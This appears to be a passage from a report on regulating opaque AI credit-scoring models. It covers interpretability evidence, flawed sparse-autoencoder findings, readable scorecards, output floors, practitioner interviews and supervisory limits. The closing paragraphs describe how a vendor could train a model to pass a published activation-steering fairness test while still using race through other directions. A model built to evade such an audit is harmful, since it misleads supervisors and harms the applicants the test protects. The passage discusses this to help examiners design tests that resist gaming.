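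The two studies concerned different subjects but found some of the same heads. Head 7 in layer 10 helped in both, and head 6 in layer 9 hindered in both, assuming the researchers numbered them the same way. These heads may therefore do some general job in completing sentences and have little to do with fair lending as such. Orgad and colleagues recommend testing a component by changing it and checking whether unrelated behaviour stays the same. A bank should have to pass that test before presenting such a head as part of its compliance mechanism.

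Tatsat and Shater also used sparse autoencoders to find features in Google's Gemma models and to steer what the models wrote about credit risk. They wrote in 2025 that such methods had potential applications but were not widely adopted in real financial systems.

### A market model and its missing controls

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, give an unusually frank account of how such evidence can go wrong. They trained a network on about 21 years of share prices and economic data, then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that represented rising, falling and flat markets. An earlier version of the paper reported that these features identified the type of market perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

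The result was an artefact, because the researchers had defined the market types partly from data that they also fed to the network, and had trained the network to predict those types as a side task. When they removed the overlapping inputs and the side task, the score fell to 0.398. A simple model using only the raw inputs scored 0.435, and features from an untrained network scored 0.364. On market types defined from separate data, the trained network's features scored 0.343 and random features scored 0.315.

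A lender could easily make the same mistake. If it defined "risky applicant" by credit score and then found a "risky applicant" feature in a network that receives credit scores, it would learn almost nothing about the network.

Another of the paper's tests shows that an intervention with a large effect can still prove little. Switching off the active features in the last layer increased the network's prediction error by 0.122, while switching off the same number of random features increased it by about 0.00002. But the network predicted returns no better than a constant guess, so Roy and colleagues conclude only that the features are connected to the output. The same caution applies to a vector that has a larger effect than the random ones in the mortgage examination.

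The paper still recommends a four-step audit for financial models. The auditor extracts features, switches them off to see what changes, measures how market conditions affect the gate that controls how much new information the network takes in, and checks whether later layers have cleaner features than earlier ones. On the researchers' own network, switching features off showed only an association, the gate's response was negligible, and there was no trend toward cleaner features.

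Roy and colleagues accept that the audit is trustworthy only with their controls, but maintain that it would reveal much more than SHAP or LIME. That seems generous, because all five of the earlier version's main findings had passed ordinary sanity checks and then failed the controls. A supervisor who followed only the four steps could have accepted all five. Any rule based on internals should at least require a comparison with an untrained network and with random features.

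### Requiring models that people can read

Rudin proposes using readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Orgad and colleagues summarise this as a call to abandon post-hoc explanations entirely, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Rudin for one of the reasons, that tools such as SHAP and LIME give unfaithful explanations. As a rule for lenders, this would let a bank use an opaque model only after showing that no readable one predicts about as well, which the bank could do with output tests alone.

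Readable models can be more flexible than a scorecard. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

risk score = f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(loan size) + ...

A validator can plot each curve and look for anything odd. The developer can also impose a monotonic constraint so that the missed-payments curve never slopes downward.

A purely additive model couldn't contain the rule in Plus. Suppose the model must deduct 100 points to refuse even the safest applicant with both maternity pay and a large loan. The separate penalties for these two conditions would have to add up to 100, so at least one would be 50 or more. Applicants who met only that condition would receive the same penalty, and ordinary tests would find it. If the developer lets inputs interact in pairs, the model could contain the rule, but a validator could read it in a small table of maternity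 pay against loan size. Forty inputs make 780 pairs, so a readable model can include only a few.

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) shows how much accuracy a lender might lose by using a scorecard instead of boosted trees, a method that adds up hundreds of small decision trees. On Taiwanese credit card data, the scorecard had an AUC of 0.719 and the trees 0.775, a substantial gap. On survey data from four East African countries, where the models predicted who had a bank account, the figures were 0.854 and 0.873. A more flexible additive model might have narrowed both gaps, but the paper didn't test one.

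The researchers' own model is a compromise. It starts with the scorecard's probability and adds a correction from boosted trees, and it was about as accurate as the trees alone (0.776 and 0.869). For each person, they also calculate how much of the prediction came from the readable part:

ρ = scorecard probability / (scorecard probability + size of correction).

A prediction counts as fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9 and as "ML-driven" if ρ is below 0.7. The model is less interpretable than its description suggests, since by this measure 65% of the Taiwanese predictions and 59% of the East African ones were ML-driven.

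In East Africa, the share of ML-driven predictions was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people, 32 points higher for people with no more than primary education than for people with more schooling, and 22 points higher for Ugandans than for Kenyans. The share hardly differed between men and women. If the same happened in lending, people who already have less access to banks would also get the least reliable explanations, and ordinary fairness statistics wouldn't reveal it.

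But the formula itself may have produced some of these gaps. Suppose the scorecard gives someone a 10% chance of having an account and the correction is 5 points. Then ρ = 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and the prediction counts as ML-driven. If the same model instead predicts the same person's chance of *not* having an account, the scorecard's figure becomes 90%, the correction is still 5 points, and ρ = 0.90/0.95, or 0.95, which counts as fully interpretable.

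Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that ρ depends on which outcome the model predicts and tends to be high when the scorecard's probability is high. Rural and less educated people are presumably less likely to have accounts, so the formula would tend to label predictions about them ML-driven even if the corrections were the same size for everyone. A supervisor would learn more by checking how often, and for whom, the correction reversed the scorecard's decision.

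Readable models need named fields, so many lenders would still use a language model to extract them from bank statements and letters.

### Allowing opaque models with other safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that current guidance requires the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Supervisors tell banks to check riskier models more strictly, and a lack of explainability makes a model riskier. They argue that supervisors may need to accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance, provided that banks assess the risks properly and manage them well.

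They suggest different limits for different uses. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, a supervisor could restrict complex methods to certain types of loan or set an output floor, which limits the harm from a faulty model even if nobody finds the fault. For example, if a standard formula requires €100 million of capital and the floor is 70% of that, a bank whose own model calculates €55 million must still hold €70 million.

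Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also describe options from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. An insurer could use a complex model only to challenge or fine-tune a traditional one, for example, or have it pass unfamiliar cases to a person. If the tools for explaining a high-risk model aren't good enough, the insurer could choose a simpler model.

An output floor does not help a refused applicant. The closest equivalent in lending might be to let the opaque model approve people whom a scorecard would refuse, but not refuse people whom the scorecard would approve. Plus could then refuse only people who had also failed the scorecard, so the notice could truthfully give the scorecard's reasons. The opaque model might still overturn the scorecard's refusals more readily for some groups than for others, so the lender would have to test for that.

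The interviews in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* suggest that many people in finance would welcome this kind of pragmatism. The researchers asked twenty professionals to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. Most treated accuracy and compliance as conditions for using a system, while ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would adopt it. Some did not object to complex models as such. One interviewee's team used unconventional data to pre-approve customers, and the bank's credit card base grew by 40%.

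These professionals wanted explanations they could use and defend, which is different from evidence about internals. One had to translate SHAP charts into simple categories for a business team that couldn't follow them. Another used a language model to put Shapley values into plain words, which makes an explanation clearer but no more faithful. A third warned that a language model's explanation may have little to do with the actual input.

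Rules influenced what firms prepared. An interviewee in a lightly regulated market said supervisors there rarely asked how a model worked. Two others believed European authorities don't allow neural networks or complex boosting in decision-making. Any such ban doesn't cover every use of machine learning, since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used it to calculate regulatory capital. The interviews can't show how common these views are, because the sample was small, mostly European and recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts.

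### What a supervisor could enforce

The American guidance of April 2026, the OCC's November framework and the EU's AI Act all allow evidence about internals, but none requires a bank to study a model's activations. The strictest rule that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found is from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates. Under its 2022 standards, a bank must not consider a vendor's model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Depending on what "fully" means, this rule could exclude every rented language model, or a bank could meet it with enough documentation. Japan's more lenient guidance accepts that a bank may have to validate a vendor's model using the best information available.

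A strict rule would affect many firms. In a 2024 survey by British regulators, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

Supervisors also have to consider what interpretability methods can certify. In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability research to be more useful in practice, wrote that verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is "currently largely unsolved", even when its weights are public. A supervisor could reasonably ask a bank to show that a particular direction or component in a model has little effect on decisions, but not yet to certify that the model contains no hidden bias.

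Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the worked examination took only 20,000 short runs for each protected trait (200 vectors on each of 100 applications). Skilled staff are scarcer. Orgad and colleagues note that the methods require a deep understanding of models' internals and familiarity with specialised software, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that regulators must invest in training their staff to evaluate AI models. Comparing approval rates takes far less expertise, so a small supervisor would probably get more from a better output audit.

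Secrecy is harder to deal with, because steering requires someone to alter the activations, and vendors are reluctant even to explain how they trained their models. If the vendor ran the examination on its own computers, the examiner would still need to confirm that the vendor had tested the version the bank uses, for instance by checking that the tested model and the bank's model gave identical scores to a set of secret applications.

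Firms could also train their models to pass a published test. If every examiner added the same racial vector at the same layer, a vendor could train its model to ignore that vector there and leave other information about race untouched. Nguyen and Tan got their best results in one model by treating race as 500 directions, so a model could pass a test of one direction and still use race through others. Examiners could reduce this problem by changing the names and layers for each test and keeping them secret until it was over.

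Firms can also train models to pass output audits, but a lender that trains its model to treat matched applicants equally at least gives equal treatment to applicants like those in the audit. Training the model to ignore an artificial change to its activations may not benefit applicants.
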